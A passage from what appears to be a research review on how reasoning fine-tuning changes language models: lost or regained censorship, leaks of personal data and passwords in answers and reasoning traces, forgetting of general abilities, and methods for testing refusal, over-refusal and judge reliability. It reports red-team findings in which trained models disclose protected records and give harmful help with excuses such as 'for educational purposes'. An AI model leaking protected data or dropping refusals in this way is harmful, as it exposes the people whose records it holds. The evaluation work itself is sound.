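Neither testbed was designed to measure the effect of reasoning training. Casademunt and colleagues did compare the Qwen models with thinking on and off, and found little difference in honesty.

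### A model that lost its censorship by accident

Bespoke Labs' *OpenThinker is a decensored reasoning model*, a February 2025 blog post, describes a model that seems to have lost its censorship unintentionally. Bespoke Labs and its partners made the OpenThinker models by supervised fine-tuning of Qwen's chat models on OpenThoughts-114k, a set of mathematics, coding and graduate-level problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. As far as the company knew, the data contained no political questions intended to remove censorship. Even so, OpenThinker answered political questions that both the original Qwen model and DeepSeek-R1 avoided.

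The company based this on a side-by-side comparison of answers from three 7-billion-parameter models. It described Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as fully in line with the views of the Chinese Communist Party, DeepSeek's distilled model as measured, and OpenThinker as a lot more straightforward. The post gives no number of prompts, scoring rule or rates. The comparison includes the model OpenThinker was fine-tuned from, but it is a developer's impression of its own product. The company published it the day after its competitor Perplexity announced a decensored model.

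If the observation is correct, it has two parts to explain: why OpenThinker lost Qwen's censorship, and why it didn't pick up DeepSeek's.

The SFT may have weakened refusals in general, including political ones. Bespoke Labs wrote that the models still seemed to refuse harmful requests, but Cho and colleagues found that OpenThinker-32B gave harmful help far more often than its starting model. Casademunt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary chat dataset, made censored Qwen models more truthful. However, when a DeepSeek model wrote the answers to the same chat questions, fine-tuning on those answers made the Qwen models less truthful. DeepSeek-R1 wrote OpenThinker's training solutions, so additional fine-tuning alone isn't a satisfactory explanation.

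The second part is easier to explain, because a student can copy only what is in its data. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples and added varying numbers of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. When the data included 30 of these answers, the student censored its responses to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores on three mathematics and science tests barely fell. It also censored more responses on other Chinese topics. A student can therefore learn censorship from very few examples, and OpenThinker's data may have had none.

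Learning to write a reasoning trace may also have helped OpenThinker answer. R1 usually leaves its trace empty when it censors an answer. When Naseh and colleagues made it begin a normal trace on 10,030 prompts it had censored, it fully answered 97.9 per cent of them. OpenThinker learned from solutions with written-out reasoning, so it may have picked up R1's way of working through problems but not its avoidance. This would not explain every case, because turning on thinking had little effect in Qwen3.

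Testing these explanations would require asking the same political questions of the starting model and of versions trained on the same problems with different kinds of solutions. Bespoke Labs did not run this experiment.

### Removing censorship on purpose

Perplexity deliberately removed censorship from DeepSeek-R1. According to Naseh and colleagues, the company identified about 300 censored topics and retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. The resulting model, R1 1776, censored none of the 10,030 prompts in Naseh and colleagues' test.

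R1 1776 became completely willing to discuss these subjects, but its answers weren't necessarily more reliable. The researchers had GPT-4.1 compare its answers with those from the original R1 with a forced trace, and GPT-4.1 judged the original R1's answer more factually accurate 58 per cent of the time.

Quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run, also reversed at least part of the change. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found that the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics when quantized to 8 bits, but none at 16 bits. Perplexity had evaluated the unquantized version during development but used the quantized one in its public service. The company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

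*The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, a forum discussion of this result, suggests that rounding may have undone the fine-tuning. For example, if quantization rounds parameters to the nearest 0.01, a parameter that fine-tuning moved from 0.430 to 0.433 would return to 0.43. One participant also pointed out that DeepSeek trained R1 in an 8-bit format, so quantizing the fine-tuned model might partly restore the original values. That applies less well to the version Rager and colleagues tested, which is built on Llama. These are conjectures, but they would explain how censorship could return without new training.

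### Censorship that survives reasoning training

DeepSeek-R1 shows that a model can go through extensive reasoning training and still be heavily censored. Naseh and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each of 96 sensitive categories. R1 censored every question in 66 of the categories and more than 90 per cent of the questions in 86 of them.

Counting only explicit refusals would miss nearly all of this censorship. In the researchers' larger set of 10,030 censored responses, only 2.7 per cent were explicit refusals. In the other 97.3 per cent, R1 left the trace empty and gave a stock statement favourable to China. For example, when asked about the historical context of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China.

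DeepSeek-V3 censored only 13.4 per cent of the 10,030 prompts, but the researchers had chosen those prompts because R1 censored them, so the gap doesn't show that reasoning training made censorship more common. If two models each censored a random 13 per cent of all questions, the second would censor only about 13 per cent of the questions that the first censored. V3 also isn't R1's starting model, so the censorship could have come from any of several stages in R1's training.

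Researchers disagree on how much of R1's censorship passed to the distilled models. Naseh and colleagues found censorship in at most 0.3 per cent of the responses from any of the six that DeepSeek released. Rager and colleagues found much more in one of them, R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which refused requests about subjects such as Taiwan and human rights that its starting model, Llama-3.3-70B, answered. This suggests that SFT on R1's output can add political refusals to a model that had none.

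Rager and colleagues used an automated crawler that starts from one forbidden topic and looks for related ones. They counted a topic as forbidden if at least half of six requests about it failed. Naseh and colleagues used a fixed set of prompts, mostly from Reddit and Twitter. The crawler is better at finding topics that a model avoids, while the fixed set gives a better idea of how often the model avoids them.

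Rager and colleagues also found an empty trace in 96 per cent of the distilled model's refusals. But when they forced the model to leave its trace empty on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three. An empty trace therefore seems to accompany censorship more than cause it.

When R1 does write a trace, the trace may include what the answer leaves out. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from articles that had been censored in China. It returned an error or a blank for 12 topics. For another 72, or 11.1 per cent, the trace contained at least one of the topic's keywords but the answer contained none. They found no such omissions for 20 neutral topics, but a sample that small would contain none nearly one time in ten even if neutral topics had the same 11 per cent rate. Keyword matching also misses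 answers that discuss the topic in other words. The omissions are still useful evidence that R1 had identified the topic.

### Personal data in the prompt

With personal data, there is no doubt that the model has the information, because researchers put it in the prompt. Kini and colleagues included privacy in their comparison of chat and reasoning models. They listed personal details of five people from the Enron email collection, such as email addresses and credit card numbers, and then asked for one of them. In some prompts, three worked examples came first, showing the assistant either giving out such details or declining to. These are the shares of responses that disclosed the requested detail:

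| Prompt | Chat models | SFT | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 86.3% | 96.7% | 81.5% |
| After three examples of disclosure | 96.5% | 88.2% | 49.7% |
| After three examples of declining | 22.4% | 82.7% | 5.1% |

Only the last row is a clear test of restraint. In the other two conditions, the user supplies the details and then asks for one of them, and the system prompt contains no instruction about confidentiality, so answering breaks no rule.

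Kini and colleagues describe the SFT models as making marginal gains in privacy, but this is true only of the middle row. In the last row, the SFT models disclosed nearly four times as often as the chat models. Their disclosure rate was high whatever the examples showed, so, as with toxicity, they may have become less responsive to the prompt rather than more prone to disclose. The size of the increase is approximate because the chat column again averages all five chat models.

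The distilled models disclosed less than the chat models in every condition, but neither the distilled models nor the study's GRPO models were trained from the chat models they were compared with.

Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, provides a properly controlled test of reinforcement learning. The developers of Apertus v1.5, an open Swiss model, published checkpoints after SFT, RLVR and DPO. Otroshi Shahreza gave each checkpoint a system prompt with three invented records, such as those of hospital patients, and a rule that it could disclose personal data only to the person concerned. A logged-in user then stated a wrong social security number or diagnosis for someone else and asked the model to correct it. The test had 270 such requests, with thinking off. The table shows how often the model disclosed the protected record:

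| Checkpoint | Apertus 8B | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 71% | 84% |
| After RLVR | 82% | 96% |
| After DPO | 97% | 95% |

RLVR raised the rate by 11 percentage points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger one. The 349,300 training prompts covered mathematics, code, instruction following and similar tasks, and none concerned safety. The increase therefore fits the definition of an unintended change, and because it was similar in both models, chance is a less likely explanation.

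RLVR increased disclosure only modestly compared with the level already present. Both models disclosed most of the records before RLVR, and in the smaller model the DPO stage increased disclosure even more than RLVR did. RLVR also didn't make the smaller model more prone to disclosure in general, because its disclosure rate for direct requests stayed roughly the same from stage to stage.

The wording of the request probably explains the difference. In 90 per cent of the replies that leaked a record, the released Apertus models said that the user's value was wrong and supplied the right one. Rewarding a model for correct answers might make it more likely to correct errors. Otroshi Shahreza did not test this explanation. Testing it would require RLVR runs with and without tasks that involve correcting mistakes.

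### Leaks in the reasoning trace

A reasoning model can disclose information in its reasoning trace as well as in its answer. Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, gave models a fictional user's profile and asked whether to share a particular item from it, such as the user's age when booking a restaurant table. The prompt told the models to replace private data with placeholders in their traces, but even the best model used placeholders in only 5 per cent of traces. Depending on the model, between 19 and 78 per cent of traces contained private data.

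The reasoning models' final answers weren't always more discreet than those of ordinary models. All four reasoning models based on Qwen2.5-32B leaked more in this test than the ordinary model. s1.1-32B leaked the most, with a privacy score 27 percentage points below the ordinary model's. Because s1.1-32B was fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, this is close to a before-and-after comparison for SFT on reasoning traces.

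Forcing three models to extend their reasoning from 175 to 1,050 tokens raised the privacy scores of their answers by about 10 points on average, but it also raised the share of reasoning traces containing private data by about 12 points. Two of the models also became less willing to share information they should have shared, so the extra caution was partly indiscriminate.

Otroshi Shahreza found the same split after switching on thinking in Qwen3-8B. The share of answers that leaked a protected record fell from 55 to 42 per cent, but 65 per cent of responses leaked one in either the answer or the trace. An instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference in any model tested. In *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025), switching on reasoning in four models lowered their answers' leak rate from 89.4 to 81.4 per cent, but some traces revealed sensitive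 conclusions that the answers left out.

Passwords can leak in the same way. According to *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never gave a password to an unauthorised user in its answers, but the summaries of its reasoning often contained the password. How much this matters depends on who can read the trace, which some services show to the user or keep in logs.

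As with refusal, comparing a model with thinking on and off doesn't measure the effect of training. Reasoning training is responsible for leaks in traces in the broader sense that it teaches a model to write traces at all. RLVR doesn't seem to have made Apertus 8B's traces much leakier. With thinking on, 88 per cent of its responses exposed protected information after SFT, and the figure stayed between 87 and 91 per cent through the later stages.

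Hiding the trace would not stop every leak. Otroshi Shahreza asked Qwen3-32B, with thinking on, whether another person in the records had a mental-health diagnosis. The model refused to answer for 75 per cent of the people who had one and 25 per cent of those who didn't, and it answered "no" for most of the others without one. It had looked up the diagnosis in its trace before refusing or answering. If half the people in the records had such a diagnosis, a refusal would mean a 75 per cent chance that the person had one.

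## Whether general abilities survive

General abilities here are those a model had before fine-tuning that the training doesn't practise: answering factual and commonsense questions, following instructions, holding a conversation, and working on tasks outside the trained domain. In most experiments, RLVR has preserved or improved these abilities. SFT has sometimes damaged them badly, though part of the damage is in how the model presents its answers, and longer training can reverse some of it.

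### The same mathematics questions, taught two ways

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics questions. One copy learned by GRPO. Another learned by SFT on reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B that had reached the right answer. A third imitated Qwen3-32B's answers with thinking switched off. These are the scores, in per cent, for the starting model and the first two copies:

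| Test | Starting model | SFT on traces | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
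| IFEval (instruction following) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (recognising false answers) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

RLVR improved every score, while SFT lowered six of the eight scores outside mathematics. Some of those losses may not reflect forgetting. HaluEval requires a yes-or-no judgement, so a model that guessed at random would score about 50 per cent. The SFT model's score of 2.3 per cent most likely means that it rarely gave its answer in a form the scoring accepted.

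Huan and colleagues summarise such results with a transferability index. They calculate the relative gain on each test, average the gains within a group of tests, divide that average by the average relative gain in mathematics, and multiply by 100. On the last four tests in the table, RLVR's average relative gain was 52 per cent, compared with 176 per cent in mathematics, so its index is 29. SFT on traces had an average relative gain of −65 per cent on those four tests and 157 per cent in mathematics, so its index is −41.

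The index can be misleading because it divides by the improvement in mathematics. The SFT copy trained without traces barely improved in mathematics, so it scored 742 on the group containing science, coding, planning and medicine. ACPBench also has a disproportionate effect on this group's index because the starting model did so poorly on it. The indices calculated from the published scores are about 84 for RLVR and 86 for SFT on traces, although the paper lists 80 and 69. Excluding ACPBench lowers the calculated indices to about 15 and zero.

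Huan and colleagues also measured how far each copy had drifted from the starting model. On IFEval prompts, the KL divergence was 0.019 for RLVR and 0.283 for SFT without traces. When they asked for a resignation email, 14 tokens in the RLVR copy's reply differed in rank from the starting model's preferences, compared with 158 for an SFT copy. The SFT copy's reply was full of words like "Wait" and "Alternatively".

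Their measure of drift in the activations fits the scores less well. On the conversational, commonsense and instruction tests, drift was almost the same for RLVR (36.9) and SFT on traces (38.2), but the RLVR copy averaged 53 per cent and the SFT copy 21 per cent. The copy trained by SFT without traces drifted about three times as far (113.7) but averaged 29 per cent, higher than the copy trained on traces.

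### Longer training and a different starting model

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suspected that earlier groups had stopped SFT too soon. They trained the same base model on 20,480 mathematics problems with traces from Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, they saw the familiar pattern of much better mathematics and worse instruction following. When they continued for eight passes, scores on coding, science and instruction following fell at first, then recovered and ended above the starting model's. Overall, the score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose from 64.2 to 68.9 per cent, and the score on LiveCodeBench, which tests coding, rose from 37.5 to 55.1.

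Responses grew very long early in training and shortened as the scores recovered. Ren and colleagues suggest that a model first imitates the length of the traces and only later learns to use the methods in them. The smallest model they tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, never benefited much. Data quality also mattered. When they replaced the traces with short human-written solutions to the same questions, which varied in quality, the 14-billion-parameter model's coding score fell to 20.4 per cent and its IFEval score to 52.8.

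The data and scoring differed from those in the earlier experiment, so this isn't an exact rerun. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 54.7 per cent on HaluEval here, compared with 35.7 per cent in the tests by Huan and colleagues. Ren and colleagues also chose base models to study what SFT adds, whereas a chat model has more existing abilities that fine-tuning could weaken.

RLVR doesn't always preserve general abilities either. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a chat model from Google, on 48,000 questions from the same mathematics dataset. GRPO improved mathematics in both, but on many other tests one model improved while the other got worse. SFT made Gemma worse across the tests outside mathematics, while Qwen improved on some knowledge and planning tests. The teacher was again a Qwen model, so its traces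 probably differed more from Gemma's own outputs than from Qwen's. Gemma's chat training could also explain part of the difference.

Cheng and colleagues think RLVR causes forgetting by narrowing the range of approaches a model uses, which lowers performance on other tasks that need an approach that has become rare. They sorted 16 answers to each of 240 questions by approach and found that GRPO reduced the Qwen model's average number of approaches per question from 3.24 to 2.66.

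### Questions lost and questions gained

An average score can stay the same while a model forgets some facts and recovers others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared answers to the same questions before and after each stage of training. Take an invented test with 1,000 questions and four options for each:

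| | Right after training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| Right before training | 580 | 120 |
| Wrong before training | 120 | 180 |

The model scores 70 per cent both times, yet it has lost 120 answers and gained 120.

Some of those losses are only luck running out. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. A guess among four options is wrong three times in four, so 300 wrong answers imply 400 guesses, 100 of them right. The model therefore knew 600 answers. If a is the accuracy and k the number of options, their measure is

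chance-adjusted forgetting = share lost − [(1 − a before) / (k − 1)] × (1 − a after)

with negative results counted as zero. Here it comes to 0.12 − 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.09, or 90 questions, which is 15 per cent of what the model knew. The adjusted gain is also 90. (For a test where accuracy falls from 80 to 70 per cent and no question moves from wrong to right, the formula gives 8 per cent forgetting, although the paper's own example says about 6.)

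The correction may be too small. It gives each of the 100 lucky answers only the average 30 per cent chance of being wrong the next time. If the model is still guessing on those questions, the chance is 75 per cent, and it would lose 75 of those answers with no change in knowledge. But a model that repeats its guesses would lose none.

Harmon and colleagues applied the measure to nearly 30 pairs of models, using 12 benchmarks with close to 100 subdivisions. They call forgetting low if it is below 10 per cent, moderate if it is from 10 to 20 per cent, and high if it is above 20 per cent.

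| Training stage | Forgetting | Gains |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or mathematics | Low to moderate | Low |
| Instruction tuning | Low to moderate, with peaks in culture and knowledge | Moderate, mainly in mathematics |
| Reasoning training from a base model | Mostly low, but moderate in knowledge and high in culture | Large in mathematics and logic |
| Reasoning training from a chat model, little data | Low | Low, except in mathematics |
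| Reasoning training from a chat model, much data | Varies by model | Varies by model |

Reasoning training from a base model caused about as much forgetting as ordinary instruction tuning, and in the same subjects. Larger models usually showed less forgetting. Averaging a trained model's parameters with those of its starting model did not reliably prevent it.

The study provides little evidence on how SFT and RLVR differ, because it pools them. In the last group, the OpenCodeReasoner models, trained with SFT on coding traces, forgot a lot in every subject. Intellect-2, trained with reinforcement learning, forgot almost nothing, but it hardly improved at mathematics either, so its training may have changed it very little.

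Some of these losses reflected the format of the answers rather than lost knowledge. The coding models sometimes refused to answer with the letter of an option when the options were numbers, or put the answer inside Python code. Harmon and colleagues used a language model to judge the answers and allow for this, but they point out that their measure can't distinguish a forgotten fact from one that the model no longer produces when asked.

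### Following instructions

Reasoning SFT most clearly damages instruction following. *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compared four reasoning models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with the chat models they were fine-tuned from. All four were trained by SFT on reasoning traces. MMLU-Pro tests broad knowledge, and IFEval gives instructions that a program can check, such as ending a reply with a certain phrase.

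| Starting model and reasoning model | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Refuses StrongREJECT prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, OpenThinker-7B | 54.4 → 39.0% | 67.8 → 34.2% | 95.2 → 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, OpenThinker-32B | 67.1 → 58.1% | 77.3 → 54.2% | 95.0 → 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, s1.1-32B | 67.1 → 43.8% | 77.3 → 37.3% | 95.0 → 49.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.5 → 71.6% | 89.8 → 76.9% | 95.6 → 89.2% |

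Conversational ability declined much less. On MT-Bench, where a judge scores two-turn conversations out of 10, scores fell by 0.1 to 0.6 points, with the larger drops in the second turn.

The 23-point fall in s1.1-32B's MMLU-Pro score seems to contradict Harmon and colleagues, who found little forgetting in the s1.1 models. Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests an explanation. They replaced each of the model's traces with a summary by GPT-4o, then let the model answer. Its score rose to 69.6 per cent, slightly above the starting model's. GPT-4o may have corrected some errors while summarising, but the model probably still had most of its knowledge, which the long traces had kept it from using.

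Summaries helped less with instruction following, raising the model's IFEval score only to 54.2 per cent, compared with the original 77.3. Zhao and colleagues attribute the losses to reasoning traces that deal mainly with the content of a request and too little with its format. In one case, R1-Distill-Llama-70B planned its answer well but added "the" to a closing sentence whose exact wording the user had specified.

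They also say that a model produces longer reasoning traces on prompts where it does worse than its starting model. This was true for R1-Distill-Llama-70B on IFEval (508 tokens against 380), but OpenThinker-7B's traces were longer where it had improved (3,145 against 2,215). Harder prompts may lead to both longer traces and more mistakes, so the comparison doesn't show that long reasoning causes the errors.

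Developers can reward instruction following directly, since a program can check many of the constraints in instructions. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train two chat models on such instructions, and the models' IFEval scores rose by 17 and 18 points. After such training, a good IFEval score may reflect practice on familiar constraints. Tu and colleagues cite IFBench, which uses 58 unfamiliar constraints, as evidence that models generalise poorly to new ones, though they also report that RLVR can improve this generalisation.

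### RL's Razor and its replies

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used SFT or RLVR to train dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. They varied the training settings and compared copies that did equally well on the new task. The RLVR copies scored nearly as well on six general benchmarks as they had before training, even without a KL penalty. The SFT copies lost general ability as they improved on the new task, most steeply when that task was mathematics.

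The name "RL's Razor" refers to their explanation. A task usually has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to find the one closest to the starting model in KL divergence. They studied this in a small image classifier that had to label each handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the classifier labels a certain even digit "4" with probability 0.6, "2" with probability 0.2, and an odd number otherwise:

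| | "4" | "2" | Odd | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Rewarded for any even label | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Trained to copy the label "2" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.61 |

Both trained versions are always correct, but copying a fixed label moves the model much further.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting across their classifier runs, regardless of training method, and 71 per cent in their language models. They also used SFT to train the classifier on the set of correct labels closest to the starting classifier. It forgot even less than the classifier trained with reinforcement learning, which is strong evidence that the training target matters more than the algorithm, at least in the small classifier.

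Chen and colleagues agree that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, but they dispute that KL divergence always predicts how much a model forgets. They trained chat models on Countdown, an arithmetic game, and measured the average change on other tasks. After SFT on a larger model's answers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 25.5 points on Countdown and lost an average of 36.4 on the other tasks. After GRPO, it gained 60.4 points on Countdown with no average loss on the other tasks. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their runs, so the penalty doesn't explain the reduced forgetting, which they attribute to on-policy data.

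One of their results is hard to reconcile with RL's Razor. They also used SFT on correct answers written by the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only a model's correct answers gives the target closest to that model among those with perfect accuracy, so this training should have caused little forgetting, but it caused much more than GRPO did for a similar gain. Presumably, repeated training on a fixed sample moves a model past the target that the sample represents. Collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting.

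Two later studies also found differences in forgetting that drift did not explain. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the reinforcement learning model drifted further than the SFT model, as measured by KL divergence, yet retained more of its earlier ability and more of the attention heads that supported it. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compares SFT with on-policy distillation, using a different measure of drift. The two models drifted almost equally far (0.01093 and 0.01092), but the SFT model retained 83 per cent of its earlier performance and the distilled model 95 per cent.

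The theory is less settled than the experiments. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves, for a simple model with one old and one new behaviour, that SFT on new data alone drives the old behaviour's share to zero. The paper's reinforcement learning objective preserves the old behaviour, but partly because its target includes that behaviour. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) argues that even correct examples can do harm because SFT also fits their style, which can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers. Its proof covers only a one-token classifier.

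### Good scores with weaker refusal

None of these benchmarks can replace a test of refusal. Ren and colleagues found that eight passes of SFT improved most of the general scores in three base models, but attacks with harmful prompts also succeeded substantially more often in all three. The attack success rate rose much less when the researchers removed the reasoning traces from the training data and kept the same questions and final solutions. Excuses such as "for educational purposes" appeared in 67 per cent of responses after training with traces, 31 per cent after training without them, and 6 per cent before training.

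Huan and colleagues' RLVR model improved on every general test, yet it is one of the nine reasoning models that gave mostly unsafe answers in Yong and Bach's tests. It was trained from a base model, so RLVR may not have removed any refusals, but its good general scores did not indicate that it would answer unsafely.

Harmon and colleagues found little forgetting in the s1.1 models, but s1.1-32B refused only about half as many harmful prompts as its starting model and abstained much less on AbstentionBench.

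The main results of Chen and colleagues could hide the same split, because they average two safety datasets together with the other tasks.

A model that refuses harmful prompts well may still have lost general abilities. When Zhao and colleagues made OpenThinker-7B skip its reasoning, its refusal rate on StrongREJECT prompts rose from 37 to 80 per cent, but its MMLU-Pro score fell from 39 to 16 per cent.

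## Tests that detect unintended shifts

A model can keep its general abilities and still refuse less, so developers have to test refusal, abstention and disclosure directly. The basic test is to give the model the same prompts before and after training and compare the responses. But responses can differ for many reasons besides training, and the noise in an ordinary evaluation is often as large as the change developers are looking for.

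### Keeping everything else the same

The baseline should be the model before fine-tuning, and both models should be tested with the same prompts, system prompt, chat format, thinking mode, sampling settings, token limit and judge.

Temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks a less probable token, can change the unsafe rate more than training does. When Latif and colleagues raised it from 1.0 to 1.3 for one Olmo 3 chat checkpoint, the unsafe rate went from 3.4 to 8.3 per cent on SORRY-Bench and from 6.0 to 14.1 per cent on AILuminate, a larger rise than RLVR caused in any of the three chat models that Cho and colleagues tested. At 1.6, the model wrote nonsense, so SORRY-Bench's own judge marked no response as fulfilling a harmful request.

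A token limit that suits the starting model may be too short for the fine-tuned one. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tracked which problems each copy gained and lost. One copy, trained by SFT on a stronger teacher's solutions, picked up the teacher's wordy style, and the share of its responses that hit the token limit rose from 16.5 to 65.3 per cent. Responses that are cut off have no final answer and count as wrong, so this training appeared to destroy the most ability even though it improved the model most. Recording how many responses hit the limit at each checkpoint reveals the problem and takes no extra effort.

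### Prompts that need a partner

Each set of prompts needs a partner set that exposes blanket behaviour, such as refusing everything:

| Behaviour | Test prompts | Partner prompts | Blanket behaviour that the partner exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Harmful requests | Harmless requests that sound dangerous | Refusing everything |
| Abstention | Unanswerable questions | Similar questions with answers | Saying "I don't know" to everything |
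| Knowledge access | Facts the model has stored | Questions with a false premise | Always supplying a name |
| Giving out withheld knowledge | Requests from someone without permission | The same requests from someone with permission | Never using the records |

XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, is the usual test for over-refusal. It has 250 harmless prompts that a cautious model might refuse and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. Some of the harmless prompts use a violent word in an innocent sense, while others ask about historical events or the private lives of fictional characters.

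Harmless prompts can't reveal unnecessary refusals if refusals aren't scored separately from safe answers. Latif and colleagues gave 32 harmless requests to two versions of a model and found no unsafe responses from either. Their scoring rules counted a refusal as safe, so both versions could have refused every request and got the same result.

To test recall of stored facts, the developer can first check that the model has stored them by supplying the original passage, as Calderon and colleagues did. The test should include facts that the starting model recalled as well as ones it didn't, because the score can't fall if the starting model got every question wrong. The developer should count right, wrong and declined answers separately, so that extra guessing isn't mistaken for better recall. To test whether the model discloses knowledge it should withhold, the developer can put invented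 records in the system prompt, as Otroshi Shahreza did.

### Judging the trace, the answer or both

A reasoning model can work out a harmful plan in its trace and then refuse in its answer. Latif and colleagues therefore used three measures:

- *Answer*: the judge reads only the final answer.
- *Either*: the judge reads the trace and the answer separately, and the response counts as unsafe if either part is unsafe.
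- *Whole*: the judge reads the complete response and gives one verdict.

Users of an open model can always read the trace, so harmful instructions there are as much of a problem as harmful instructions in the answer. But when the starting model is a chat model that writes no trace, the answer-only rate gives a fairer comparison, because counting the trace gives the trained model an extra text in which to fail. The trace rate can still be reported alongside it.

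The measures can also contradict each other. In 1,600 responses from one model, the judge rated 262 answers unsafe, but it rated 41 of the whole responses containing those answers safe. Length may be part of the reason, because the evaluation code gave the judge only the first 4,000 and last 2,000 characters of a long text, which could leave out harmful material in the middle of a trace. Reasoning training tends to lengthen traces, so this truncation could hide more after training than before.

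The choice of judge model matters at least as much. On the same set of responses, Claude Haiku marked about 23 per cent unsafe, a GPT model 16 per cent and Claude Opus 11 per cent. Much of the gap came from borderline explanations and long discussions of harmful subjects, which only Haiku tended to flag.

A strict judge may not be equally strict with both checkpoints, so two judges can disagree about whether training made a model more or less safe. Latif and colleagues report that their judges ranked checkpoints in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but their examples include an exception. For the Olmo 3 model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on general prompts, Haiku's labels gave an unsafe rate of 67 per cent, up from 50 per cent for the base model, while Opus's labels gave 21 per cent, down from 28. Opus declined to score some of the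 most sensitive material, which may explain part of the reversal, but the disagreement still casts some doubt on the large increase in Haiku's labels. Developers could guard against this by having a second judge label the same responses and having people check a sample of the disagreements.

### When there is no answer to judge

VibeThinker-3B gave a final answer to only 63.8 per cent of the AILuminate prompts, or 765 of 1,200. Its unsafe rate depends heavily on what a missing answer counts as:

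| Treatment of the 435 missing answers | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 140 / 765 = 18.3% |
| Count them as safe | 140 / 1,200 = 11.7% |
| Count them as unsafe | 575 / 1,200 = 47.9% |

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the ordinary chat model of the same size, had an unsafe rate of 15.5 per cent and answered every prompt. VibeThinker therefore looks less safe than the chat model if its missing answers are left out, and safer if they count as refusals. Latif and colleagues left them out and reported the share of prompts answered next to the unsafe rate. They point out that a missing answer isn't a refusal, since the model may have run out of tokens before it finished.

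Excluding missing answers can also bias the comparison. If the model reasons longest about the most harmful requests, those requests are the most likely to be excluded. It is better to raise the token limit and rerun the unfinished prompts. If some still have no answer, reporting the lowest and highest possible rates shows how much they could matter.

### Two runs of the same checkpoints

Greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, often doesn't give the same responses every time. Latif and colleagues twice compared VibeThinker-3B with a version they had tuned for safety with GRPO. Both runs used greedy decoding, the same 200 harmful prompts and the same recorded settings. The tuned model's unsafe rate was 3.0 percentage points higher than the original's in the first run and 5.5 points lower in the second. Someone who had seen only one run would have confidently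 concluded that the tuning made the model less safe or safer, depending on the run.

At most one response in 100 was identical across the two runs. Two responses to the same prompt typically matched for the first 400 or 500 characters and then diverged. The likely cause is rounding. A server processes many requests together, and how they are grouped affects the order in which it adds numbers, which can change the last few digits of the result. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that small change is enough to switch which one ranks higher, and all the text after it can differ.

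Xu and colleagues tested this explanation on 200 mathematics problems. With 64 requests running at once, an unchanged model switched between right and wrong answers on 16 problems from one greedy run to the next. When they sent requests one at a time, this happened on four. Grouping requests therefore causes most of the variation, but not all of it.

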